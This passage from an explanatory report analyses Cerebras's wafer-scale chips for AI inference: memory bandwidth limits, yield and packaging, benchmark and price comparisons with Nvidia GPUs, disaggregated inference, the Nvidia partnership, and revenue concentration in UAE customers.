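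Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). At 16 bits per weight, a B200 would read about 26 GB of weights per token, which raises its ceiling to about 310 tokens a second. Its memory still has to hold all 93 GB, because the next token may need different experts.

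The limit mostly doesn't apply to prefill, because the GPU can read the weights once for all the tokens in the prompt. During decode, operators can similarly reduce the reading per token by batching, or serving several users together. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of, say, 50 users. Batching greatly increases total output but doesn't give any single user a faster answer.

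### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives 15 times the speed

The WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, but Cerebras advertises a speed gain of "up to 15 times". That matches its test of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, which ran at 2,457 tokens a second on Cerebras and 164 on a GPU-based service. The GPU service was almost three times as fast as the ceiling of 57 tokens a second for one B200, while Cerebras reached less than 2% of its own ceiling.

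Engineers can beat the ceiling for a single package by splitting the model across several GPUs. The model calculates in successive stages called layers, and each GPU holds a slice of every layer. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second between them, which raises the ceiling to about 457 tokens a second. But each GPU then has only part of each result. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster communication between GPUs, explains that the GPUs must exchange and add up their partial results twice in every layer.

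These exchanges limit how much speed an operator can gain by adding chips. At Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modeled the limit in *Efficient LLM Inference*:

time per token = the longer of reading time and computing time + time for exchanges

Davies and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights, on chips with half the bandwidth of a B200. The ceiling for one user was 486 tokens a second with 8 chips, about 1,200 with 32 and about 2,100 with 128. Going from 8 chips to 128 multiplied the bandwidth by 16 but the speed by only a little more than four. The model has 80 layers, and they assume three exchanges between chips per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds on the larger systems. Those 240 exchanges take 0.36 milliseconds per token, so even chips with unlimited bandwidth could not exceed about 2,800 tokens a second. *Inference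 economics of language models* (2025) finds the same kind of ceiling for Nvidia's older H100, and a best number of GPUs for each model.

Exchanging data between GPUs can take up most of the time needed to generate a token. *FLINT* (2026), a study of models too large to run on a few GPUs, attributes 52% to 85% of that time to communication and waiting when the system handles one to four requests at once. Computation takes at most 1.9%.

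A wafer also has delays. The table applies the same formula to the 16-bit, 70-billion-parameter model on four WSE-3s, the fewest that can hold it.

| Step | Time per token |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 6.7 microseconds |
| Arithmetic, done during the reading | 9.0 microseconds |
| Four trips between wafers, at 5 microseconds each | 20 microseconds |
| 240 exchanges within wafers, at 0.8 microseconds each | 192 microseconds |
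| Total, counting only the longer of the first two | 221 microseconds |

That gives a ceiling of about 4,500 tokens a second instead of 150,000. The estimate is rough because Davies and colleagues assume the 0.8 microseconds for a hypothetical wafer with fewer dies than the WSE-3. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading because the chip's computing power is lower than the advertised 125 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 petaflops.

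At 2,457 tokens a second, each token takes about 407 microseconds, nearly twice the estimate. Software probably accounts for part of the gap. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running models on a wafer-scale chip, describes several sources of delay. Each core, or small processor, connects only to its neighbors, so a message across the wafer passes through hundreds of them. A broadcast to all cores takes 100 to 1,000 clock cycles, and consulting the host computer takes about 7,000. When the host made the decisions needed during a run, such as which expert to use next, the host accounted for 65% to 78% of the time per step.

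He and colleagues moved those decisions onto the wafer, which added 25 to 40 microseconds per token, or 7.6% to 9.5%, compared with software that fixes every step in advance. A token therefore took a few hundred microseconds, even though some of the models they tested had as few as 9 billion parameters. A wafer can read a model that small in about one microsecond, so memory bandwidth was not the bottleneck.

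The drop from 2,625 to 15 has two causes. Cerebras's measured speed is about 43 times a single B200's ceiling of 57 tokens a second, so the wafer's other delays account for the drop from 2,625 to 43. The drop from 43 to 15 comes from GPUs sharing the work. This split is approximate, because the GPU service may have used smaller weights, and either side may have used a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check in batches. The general principle is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

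### SRAM and high-bandwidth memory

The WSE-3 gets its bandwidth from static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the chip among the circuits that do the arithmetic. GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of separate memory chips beside the processor. SRAM typically uses six transistors per bit, while HBM needs only one transistor and a capacitor. HBM therefore fits far more data in the same space, but that data has to pass through the connection between the stacks and the processor.

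| | WSE-3 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the weights | SRAM on the chip | HBM beside the chip |
| Capacity | 44 GB | about 190 GB |
| Bandwidth | 21,000 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Time to read the whole memory once | about 2 microseconds | about 24 milliseconds |
| Units needed to hold a 140 GB model | 4 | 1 |

The wafer has 900,000 active cores, each with about 48 kilobytes of its own SRAM. A single core reads only about 23 GB a second, but all of them can read at once, so the wafer's bandwidth is the sum of theirs.

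GPUs have some SRAM too, but a B200 has only about 1/250 as much as the WSE-3, far too little for a large model. Cerebras devotes half its wafer's area to SRAM and still gets only 44 GB. One stack of recent HBM holds 36 GB, according to Xie and colleagues, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra package has eight stacks, or 288 GB.

The memory shortage comes more from SRAM itself than from Cerebras's design. *Ouroboros* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a design for a different wafer-scale chip of the same size, which computes inside its memory and holds 54 GB. The memory capacity of Cerebras's chips has grown slowly since the second generation.

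| Chip | Manufacturing process | Active cores | SRAM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nanometers | 400,000 | 18 GB | 9 petabytes a second |
| WSE-2 | 7 nanometers | 850,000 | 40 GB | 20 petabytes a second |
| WSE-3 | 5 nanometers | 900,000 | 44 GB | 21 petabytes a second |

### Splitting a model across wafers

A model that does not fit on one wafer must be spread over several. The 140 GB model needs at least four, and a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters (1,000 GB) needs at least 23.

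Cerebras gives each wafer a group of consecutive layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. With four wafers and 80 layers, the first might run layers 1 to 20 and pass its result to the second, and so on. The result for one token is only about 16 kilobytes in this model, so it does not need a fast connection. That suits the WSE-3, which can send and receive 150 GB a second, less than GPUs can.

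The extra wafers let the system serve more users, because the first wafer can start on another user's token as soon as it has passed the previous one on. They do not speed up any one user's answer, since each token still has to go through the wafers in turn. GPUs can speed up a single answer by each holding a slice of every layer, but this method requires frequent exchanges of data, and the links between wafers are too slow to handle those well.

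For training, Cerebras can keep the weights in separate memory cabinets and send them to the wafer as needed. Doing the same for inference would bring back the memory limit and make it much worse. At 150 GB a second, sending 140 GB takes almost a second, so the system would generate about one token a second for a single user. Fast inference therefore requires keeping the weights on the wafers.

The wafers also need room for the key-value (KV) cache, in which the system stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Patel and Singh give its size for one user at 16 bits as:

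2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

The first 2 is there because the cache stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values. Each layer has several heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 42.9 GB, nearly all the memory on a wafer.

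Four wafers have 176 GB, which leaves 36 GB after the weights. That is enough to hold the cache for about 26 users with 4,000 tokens each, but not for one user with 128,000 tokens. Each CS-3 comes with a separate computer that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, where the system can put parts of the cache it does not need immediately, but a long conversation still takes up SRAM while it is in use.

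### Why earlier wafer-sized chips failed

The advantages of a very large chip were well known long before Cerebras. Gene Amdahl co-founded Trilogy Systems, which tried in the 1980s to build a mainframe computer from chips 2.5 inches on a side. It failed, as did every other attempt to sell wafer-scale chips before Cerebras, according to the prospectus.

A major obstacle was yield, the share of chips that work. Even a very good factory leaves a few microscopic defects on each wafer. A chipmaker normally prints dozens of identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies, cuts them apart and throws away the bad ones. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is:

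yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported density of 0.001 defects per square millimeter, or 0.1 per square centimeter, for the process that makes the WSE-3. At that density, the chance that an 8 cm² die has no defects is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. For a 462 cm² wafer, the chance is exp(−46.2), or about one in 100 billion billion. The average wafer has about 46 defects, so a wafer-sized chip has to work despite them.

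More detailed yield formulas give similar results. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a review of the field, estimates that about 60% of the dies in the WSE-2 have no defects, which would leave about 34 of the 84 faulty. Cerebras cannot throw those away without breaking up its chip, so it has to make them usable.

The WSE-3 can tolerate faulty cores because its cores are small and it has spares. Of its 970,000 cores, 900,000 are active. When a core is faulty, the chip shuts it down and routes data around it. Memory makers had long used spares in this way, and GPU makers do too. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 large cores and uses 132.

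The smaller a core is, the less silicon each defect disables. A WSE-3 core covers about 0.05 mm², while an H100 core covers about 6 mm². Cerebras calculates that the 46 defects would disable 2.2 mm² of the WSE-3, while 59 defects on a wafer of H100s would disable 361 mm², about 164 times as much. The calculation assumes that every defect hits a different core, although Cerebras concedes that other circuits may take up as much as half of a chip and that a cluster of defects could still ruin a chip. Kundu and colleagues give the same figures but appear to have taken them from Cerebras, so this is not independent confirmation.

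The calculation also doesn't explain most of the spare cores. The chip has 70,000 inactive cores for an expected 46 defects, or about 1,500 per defect. Routing around a fault probably takes some healthy neighbors out of use, and other cores may be too slow or use too much power. The method seems to work, since nearly all the wafers that the manufacturer, TSMC, delivers are good enough to use, Xie and colleagues write. But it adds to the cost because each batch needs its own masks, the stencils that print the circuits, for the upper layers of wiring.

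The second problem was connecting the dies. Chip factories print a wafer one patch at a time, and no patch can be larger than about 858 mm². They leave narrow strips called scribe lines between the dies, where a saw later cuts. Cerebras and TSMC found a way to run wires across these strips, joining the 84 dies into one chip. Data can then move between dies almost as easily as within one, without the extra power and delay of leaving the silicon.

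### Power, cooling and packaging

The CS-3, the computer built around the WSE-3, feeds the wafer about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, a current of about 25,000 amperes. Most chips receive power from their edges, but across a whole wafer the voltage would fall too far before it reached the middle. Cerebras instead delivers the current straight through the face of the wafer from 84 power converters, one for each die.

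Nearly all of that power turns into heat, about 50 watts for each square centimeter. Water carries the heat away through fine channels in a copper plate pressed against the wafer. The water has to enter the system at about 21°C, while Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs can use water as warm as 45°C. Cerebras therefore depends on a large chiller plant at its Oklahoma data center, whereas operators of Nvidia's racks can rely on outside air for cooling for more of the year.

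Heat also makes materials expand, and a circuit board expands more than silicon. On an ordinary chip the connections can flex enough to absorb the difference, but across a wafer 21.5 centimeters wide the difference would break some of them. Cerebras developed a flexible connector to go between the wafer and the board, and lets the wafer slide slightly against the copper plate. It also had to build its own machines to assemble the parts. Much of its early money went into this packaging. Kundu and colleagues judge that Cerebras has solved these problems "at the first order", at a high cost, but that the solutions' long-term reliability remains uncertain.

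### The comparisons in the prospectus

In its prospectus, Cerebras says the WSE-3 is 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 and has 19 times as many transistors, 250 times as much on-chip memory and 2,625 times as much memory bandwidth. The size figure compares the WSE-3 with only one of the two dies in a B200 package, each about 800 mm², while the other three figures compare it with the whole package.

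| | Against one B200 die | Against the two-die package |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 58 times | 29 times |
| Transistors | 38 times | 19 times |
| On-chip memory | 500 times | 250 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 5,250 times | 2,625 times |

Customers use the whole B200 package, so it is a better unit of comparison than a single die. By that measure, the WSE-3 is about 29 times larger but has only 19 times as many transistors, so the B200 packs its transistors more densely. Cerebras does state which unit it is using, and its other figures would have looked more impressive if it had measured everything against a single die.

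The comparison of on-chip memory excludes HBM, where a GPU keeps nearly all of its data. With HBM included, a B200 has about four times as much memory as a WSE-3. The bandwidth figure compares the WSE-3's SRAM with the B200's HBM, which is fair for a large model because that is where each chip keeps the weights.

### What the CS-4 changed

Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4 on 18 August, three months after the IPO, and planned to ship the first systems that quarter. It is a rack with three wafers, each called a WSE-3 Turbo. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) describe these as the same 5-nanometer chip running at twice the clock speed. (SemiAnalysis is not entirely detached here, since its founder praises the CS-4 in Cerebras's announcement.)

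| | CS-3 wafer | CS-4 wafer | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, petabytes a second | 21.6 | 43.2 | 129.6 |
| Advertised computing power, petaflops | 125 | 250 | 750 |
| Data on and off, terabits a second | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |

Cerebras's announcement compares one CS-3 wafer with a full CS-4 rack, which makes a twofold improvement per wafer look sixfold. It also claims that the CS-4 generates tokens for each user up to twice as fast as the CS-3 and up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. In the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model, reading the weights takes only about 3% of the time per token, so doubling memory bandwidth alone would hardly increase speed, although Cerebras calls bandwidth "the determining factor". A faster clock also speeds up arithmetic and communication within the wafer, which probably explains most of the gain.

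The higher clock speed takes more power. A CS-4 rack uses 125 to 135 kilowatts, or more than 40 per wafer, compared with about 23 for a CS-3. To deliver this power, Cerebras moved the last stage of power conversion from about 50 millimeters from the processor, as on conventional GPU boards, to about half a millimeter. Speed doubles, but power use nearly doubles too, and Xie and colleagues expect "at best a slight improvement" in performance per watt.

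Cerebras nonetheless claims up to ten times more throughput per watt. On its product page, it bases a similar claim of ten times more token capacity on "internal benchmarking and projections" (Cerebras, 2026). Some of the gain may come from using other companies' chips for prefill and the wafers only for decode, which the CS-4 makes easier. Cerebras's machines would then spend all their time on the stage where their bandwidth helps most.

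Wafers are still short of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs at least 23 of them. Direct links between wafers have cut the delay on each transfer from 5 microseconds to as little as 2, so the delays for a token passing through all 23 could total 46 microseconds instead of 115.

Cerebras says the new links will allow models with more than 50 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of that size would fill at least 1,137 wafers, or 379 racks. If the data for each token had to pass through every wafer in turn, the transfers alone would take about 2.3 milliseconds, which would limit one user to about 440 tokens a second.

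## How Cerebras compares with Nvidia

The case that Cerebras made to investors combined four claims:

- Inference will grow faster than training.
- Users will pay more for faster answers.
- Only wafer-scale chips can produce answers that fast.
- Nvidia cannot easily follow.

If all four hold, Cerebras can win business from Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion, more than 400 times what Cerebras reported for 2025. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70% to 75% of the AI chip market for the rest of the decade.

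### The growth of inference

Inference is likely to grow because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate tokens before they answer, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, call a model at each step. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a comparison of AI services, says that inference already accounts for most of the growth in computing spending at the largest AI users, but it cites only older papers on energy use for this claim.

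*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), a post on Cerebras's blog, cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand for inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data center capacity grows only 2.2-fold. Neither forecast covers training. Together they imply that each megawatt of capacity will have to produce about 11 times as many tokens. That would favor machines with high total output per watt, which are not always the ones that answer a single user fastest.

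### Measured speed

Most independent tests use gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to run. Many companies serve it on different hardware. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 18 of these services by sending each a prompt of 10,000 tokens and timing the answer. Gao and colleagues did the same with 19.

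SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* measured how many tokens a second GPUs processed in total while serving many users at once, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. One B200 processed 44,489 tokens a second. That total appears to include the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers, so the GPU was generating about 4,900 tokens a second for roughly 100 users. The ranking does not include Cerebras.

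| Test | Hardware | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Cerebras | One test request, others unknown | 2,988 |
| Artificial Analysis | Cerebras | One test request, others unknown | 1,652 |
| Artificial Analysis | Fireworks, on GPUs | One test request, others unknown | 615 |
| Artificial Analysis | Groq's own chips | One test request, others unknown | 473 |
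| SemiAnalysis | One Nvidia B200 | About 100 (estimate) | 50 |

Cerebras was the fastest provider, but by less than its advertised "up to 15 times". It was 2.4 times as fast as the runner-up, Eigen AI, and 2.7 times as fast as Fireworks. It was 47 times as fast as the slowest of the 18 services, which produced 35 tokens a second. The size of its lead therefore depends heavily on which GPU service it is compared with. In another test, with the model set to reason for longer, Artificial Analysis measured 1,787 tokens a second on Cerebras and 699 on the next fastest service, SambaNova, which also makes its own chips.

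Gao and colleagues measured a speed 81% higher than Artificial Analysis did with the same model and prompt length, and the reason is unclear. The slowest service they tested was also much faster, at 248 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis reports the median over 72 hours, so its figure is the safer guide to the speed a customer would get.

Gao and colleagues list Cerebras among the services that ran the model at 16 bits, so its speed did not come from compressing the model. They found that six of the 19 services used 8-bit weights or similar shortcuts, and that these scored 9 points lower on average on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics test.

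Cerebras's speed matters most when the output is long. Three other services sent their first token sooner, all within 0.4 seconds. But gpt-oss-120B generates reasoning before its answer, and Cerebras finished the reasoning first. The answer began after 1.68 seconds on Cerebras, compared with 3.63 seconds on Fireworks.

Academic tests of the hardware itself are scarcer. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured training, not inference, on the older WSE-2. With larger models, the chip used 92% to 93% of its cores but reached only about 20% of its peak computing speed. Memory bandwidth did not limit its speed, which fits Cerebras's account of its design. Hu and colleagues also tested machines from SambaNova and Graphcore but declined to rank the three because they considered a fair comparison too difficult.

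### What buyers pay for speed

In spring 2026 Cerebras charged $0.45 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120B, the highest price among 18 services and 4.5 times the lowest. By autumn Artificial Analysis was also comparing the time and cost of whole tasks, such as coding and document analysis. In its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, Cerebras was fastest at 0.9 minutes per task, followed by SambaNova at 3.0. Cerebras appears to have cost about $0.76 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras*, while the cheapest provider, CoreWeave, cost $0.07.

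The GPU cloud Crusoe took 4.9 minutes and cost $0.12. A customer who chose Cerebras over Crusoe would pay $0.64 more to save four minutes, or $9.60 for each hour of waiting avoided. The extra money is well spent if a programmer is idle until the answer arrives, but wasted if the task runs overnight with nobody waiting.

Cerebras advertises 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud on this model for less than twice the price, and calls this an 8.4-fold advantage in price-performance. The calculation divides each service's speed for a single user by its price per token. At these prices, a dollar buys about half as many tokens from Cerebras as from the median GPU cloud.

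Some customers pay for speed, and OpenAI's contract is the largest example. Public prices don't show how many customers would pay for it. They also don't show what it costs Cerebras to run the service, since a company can set prices below cost to win customers.

### Speed for one user and total output

One machine can be faster than another for each user and still produce fewer tokens per dollar. Suppose two machines cost the same to buy and run. The first gives 10 users 2,000 tokens a second each, for a total of 20,000. The second gives 1,000 users 50 tokens a second each, for a total of 50,000. The first is 40 times as fast for each user, but the second produces 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar.

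GPU operators can choose a point between these extremes. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* explains that adding users to a GPU makes each user's tokens arrive more slowly. A test that reports only the speed of one request doesn't show how many users a machine can serve at once, and Cerebras does not publish how many its machines serve at full speed.

Energy comparisons run into the same problem. Gao and colleagues could not meter Cerebras's machines, so they estimated the energy from the wafer's rated power, with allowances for average use and for cooling:

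23,000 watts × 0.70 × 1.20 ÷ 2,988 tokens per second = about 6.5 joules per token

This assumes that a single user has the wafer to itself. Gao and colleagues then reduce the figure to 0.18 joules to allow for sharing, which makes Cerebras the most efficient of the 19 services. The reduction implies that about 36 users share the wafer at once, all at full speed, but they give no evidence for that number. The formula also counts only one wafer's power. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 GB and needs at least six wafers.

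The same formula gives about 0.16 joules per output token for the B200 in SemiAnalysis's test. If each wafer served 36 users at full speed, Cerebras would roughly match the GPU's energy use per token while answering each user about 60 times as fast. With one user per wafer, it would use about 40 times as much energy per token. The available data don't show where actual energy use falls between these two cases. Gao and colleagues' estimates of energy per correct answer don't help because they are inconsistent. Their worked example for Cerebras gives 670 joules, while their headline figure is 6.2.

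### Streaming a large model from outside the wafer

The number of users can even reverse a ranking. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) illustrates this with a calculation for a model with 180 billion parameters, which take up 360 GB at 16 bits. In one setup, a WSE-3 fetches all the weights from outside memory for every token. In the other, five of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs hold the weights in their own memory.

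| | WSE-3 with streamed weights | Five H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token, one user | 300 milliseconds | 21.5 milliseconds |
| Total output, one user | 3.3 tokens a second | 47 tokens a second |
| Total output, about 41,700 users | 139,000 tokens a second | Not calculated |

With one user, the wafer is 14 times slower. With 41,700 users, it applies each weight 41,700 times before fetching the next, which greatly increases its total output, although each user still waits 300 milliseconds per token. Janapa Reddi concludes that matching that output would take about 15,000 H100s.

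That conclusion is unfair to the GPUs, because it counts only one user for each group of five GPUs. GPUs can also batch users, which greatly reduces the number needed. The wafer's total of 41,700 users is also unrealistic for conversations, because sharing its 44 GB of memory among them leaves about 1 megabyte each. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, that would hold the cache for three tokens.

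These results are calculated rather than measured, and Cerebras does not normally serve inference this way. It would spread this language model over at least nine wafers. Janapa Reddi also had to guess how fast the weights could reach the wafer, and chose 1.2 terabytes a second. The CS-3's outside connection carries 1.2 terabits a second, an eighth as much. At that speed, each token would take about 2.4 seconds.

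Streaming works much better for training, which processes many examples together. When Hu and colleagues streamed the weights of a small GPT-2 model, training slowed by only about 20%.

### Dividing inference between machines

Reading a prompt takes mostly arithmetic, in which the WSE-3's advantage is much smaller than in memory bandwidth. The wafer performs about 15.6 petaflops on 23 kilowatts, while a B200 performs about 2.25 petaflops on one kilowatt, or roughly three times as much per watt. An operator with both kinds of machine can therefore save power by giving each the stage that suits it, an arrangement called disaggregated inference:

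1. Software sends the user's prompt to a group of GPUs or similar chips.
2. These chips process the whole prompt and build its key-value cache.
3. The network copies the cache to the Cerebras machines.
4. The wafers use it to write the answer, one token at a time.

The copying adds little delay. For a 10,000-token prompt to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache is about 3.3 GB, which a CS-3 can receive in about 22 milliseconds.

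Amazon and Cerebras announced a plan of this kind in March 2026, in which Amazon's Trainium chips would process the prompts and Cerebras's CS-3s would generate the answers. By November, according to Talpade, Amazon's cloud division was one of four companies with early access to Cerebras's software for dividing the work. The first production results that Cerebras published came from a system that used AMD's GPUs instead of Trainium to process the prompts.

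That pairing served gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras's cloud. Talpade reports five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3s working alone, with no loss of speed. The company made the measurement itself, over a few hours on 14 November. The comparison is with Cerebras's earlier setup and includes no absolute figures, so it doesn't show whether the combination produces more output per watt than GPUs alone.

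The result suggests that reading prompts had been a very poor use of the wafers. If moving that work elsewhere accounts for the whole fivefold gain, it had been taking up at least 80% of the wafers' capacity. Cerebras plans to divide the work this way across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027. This should lower its cost per token, but Cerebras will depend more on other companies' chips.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq, and other rivals

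Nvidia was able to compete on speed without building a wafer-sized chip by licensing technology from Groq, a smaller company. Like Cerebras, Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM, but it spreads them over hundreds of chips of ordinary size. The December 2025 deal, in which Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, was reportedly worth about $20 billion. In March 2026, two months before the Cerebras IPO, Nvidia presented a rack of 256 Groq chips to work alongside its GPUs. The rack has 128 GB of SRAM, almost the same as the 132 GB in Cerebras's later CS-4 rack.

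The claim that Nvidia could not easily follow Cerebras was already weak when Cerebras sold its shares, because Nvidia had paid for access to a similar kind of memory. That memory would not necessarily let Nvidia match Cerebras's speed. Groq's cloud service ran at less than a third of Cerebras's speed in the spring tests, although it used an earlier generation of chips. Splitting a model across hundreds of chips also causes communication delays that a wafer reduces.

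Cerebras has other competitors. Google released its seventh-generation AI chip, Ironwood, in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping Trainium3 a month later. Both companies can install their chips in their own huge clouds without winning over an outside buyer. AMD's MI355X reached 87% of the B200's output in SemiAnalysis's test, at the same cost per token. Start-ups such as d-Matrix and Etched are designing chips for the type of model that now dominates AI. Patel and Singh consider GPUs the most flexible choice, but specialized chips better for large, steady workloads.

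### Software and manufacturing

Nvidia's position also depends on CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write code for its GPUs. Researchers usually develop new models and tools on Nvidia's chips first, and moving them to another chip takes time and can introduce errors. This advantage is strongest in training and research, where people constantly change their code.

It matters less to a customer who rents inference, because that customer sends text to a service and gets text back without needing to know which chip produced it. Cerebras has to adapt each model itself, and every model it offers takes up scarce wafers. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis listed only gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras's public service, at two reasoning settings. The model was more than a year old and scored 4 on the firm's index of intelligence. Fast answers are worth less to customers who need a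 better model.

Both companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips. Cerebras has no other supplier for its wafers and lists this as a risk in its prospectus. Another manufacturer could not easily take over, because Cerebras developed the wiring between the dies with TSMC. Nvidia faces the same danger from an earthquake or a conflict over Taiwan, but it is a much larger customer and has more influence over how TSMC divides its capacity.

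Cerebras does have one advantage in supply, because its wafers don't need high-bandwidth memory, which has been in short supply since 2025. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Pairing the wafers with GPUs gives up part of this advantage, since the GPUs need that memory.

### The partnership of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership to divide inference between their machines. Racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs process the prompts, CS-3s generate the answers, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two. Some customers had already begun installing the combination in their own data centers, and Cerebras planned to offer it on its cloud before the end of the year. The companies intend to add Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.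 They are also considering using Nvidia's standard rack design and its technology for connecting chips.

The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026), so it is unclear whether Nvidia has committed to buy or sell any Cerebras machines. Cerebras shares rose as much as 26% on news of the partnership and closed up 17.3%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026).

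For two years, promoters of Cerebras had presented it as one of the few companies that could challenge Nvidia. Barron's wrote that the deal had turned its biggest threat into an ally, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). In *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, the industry analyst Peddie (2026) wrote that two companies with rival approaches to AI computing "now share a rack plan".

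The partnership supports the claim that Cerebras's wafers generate answers faster than GPUs, because Nvidia agreed to pair its GPUs with Cerebras's machines even though it already had Groq's technology. But the partnership weakens the idea that Cerebras will replace Nvidia, because customers who buy the combined system still buy GPUs. The companies also describe their target as the "premium range" of the inference market, which is only part of it.

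Neither Nvidia nor Cerebras needs the other's hardware to process prompts on one type of chip and generate answers on another. Nvidia can use Groq's chips to generate answers, and Cerebras had shown two weeks earlier that AMD's GPUs could process the prompts.

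## Revenue from the United Arab Emirates

Two organizations in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. According to the company's prospectus, 62% came from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and 24% from G42, the technology group whose planned investment had delayed the first IPO. Investors call this dependence on a few buyers customer concentration and usually measure it by the largest customers' share of revenue.

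In its accounts, Cerebras defines a customer as anyone it invoices directly. G42 owns a cloud service that runs on Cerebras computers, and Cerebras records G42's purchases for that service as revenue from G42, however many organizations use the machines. Cerebras's technology may therefore have had more users than the figures suggest, but the company still relied on G42 to order and pay for the machines.

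### What G42 and MBZUAI bought

G42 invests in AI, data centers and cloud computing. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. MBZUAI, a graduate university that specializes in AI research, is named after the president.

G42's main purchase was Condor Galaxy, a series of supercomputers built from Cerebras machines. The two companies used them for regional AI projects, according to *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The projects included Jais, an Arabic and English language model that MBZUAI helped develop, and Sherkala, a Kazakh model. In the first half of 2024, G42 spent $119.1 million with Cerebras and accounted for 97% of its hardware revenue.

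G42 had also committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services, about 18 times Cerebras's total revenue for 2023. Cerebras recorded roughly $434 million of revenue from G42 from 2023 through 2025, less than a third of the commitment. Adding MBZUAI's purchases in 2025 brings the total to about $750 million. The rest of the commitment may have been awaiting delivery.

MBZUAI, the university behind most of the growth in hardware revenue in 2025, mainly bought computers for its own use. Together, the two customers spent about $439 million that year, while Cerebras's hardware revenue from all customers was $358 million. Even if they bought all of that hardware, they must also have spent at least $80 million on cloud and other services, more than half of Cerebras's revenue from those services.

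### Had Cerebras diversified?

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but most of the lost share went to MBZUAI. The prospectus describes G42 and MBZUAI as related parties with respect to each other, so the fall in G42's share overstates how much Cerebras diversified. Under US accounting rules, two organizations are related if, for example, one controls the other or can strongly influence its decisions, or if the same owner controls both.

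The table gives each listed customer's share of revenue and, in the last column, the share from all other customers. The last column's figures for 2023 and 2024 are maximums because Cerebras did not report a separate share for MBZUAI, which may already have been a small customer.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | Not given | At most $13 million |
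| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | Not given | At most $18 million |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | Not given | At most $44 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% | $12 million |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% | $71 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% | $50 million |

The quarterly shares come from the report for the first quarter of 2026, in which Cerebras (2026) calls its two largest buyers Customer A and Customer B. They are almost certainly MBZUAI and G42. The company describes them as related to each other, and Customer A owed 78% of unpaid invoices at the end of 2025, the same share the prospectus gives for MBZUAI.

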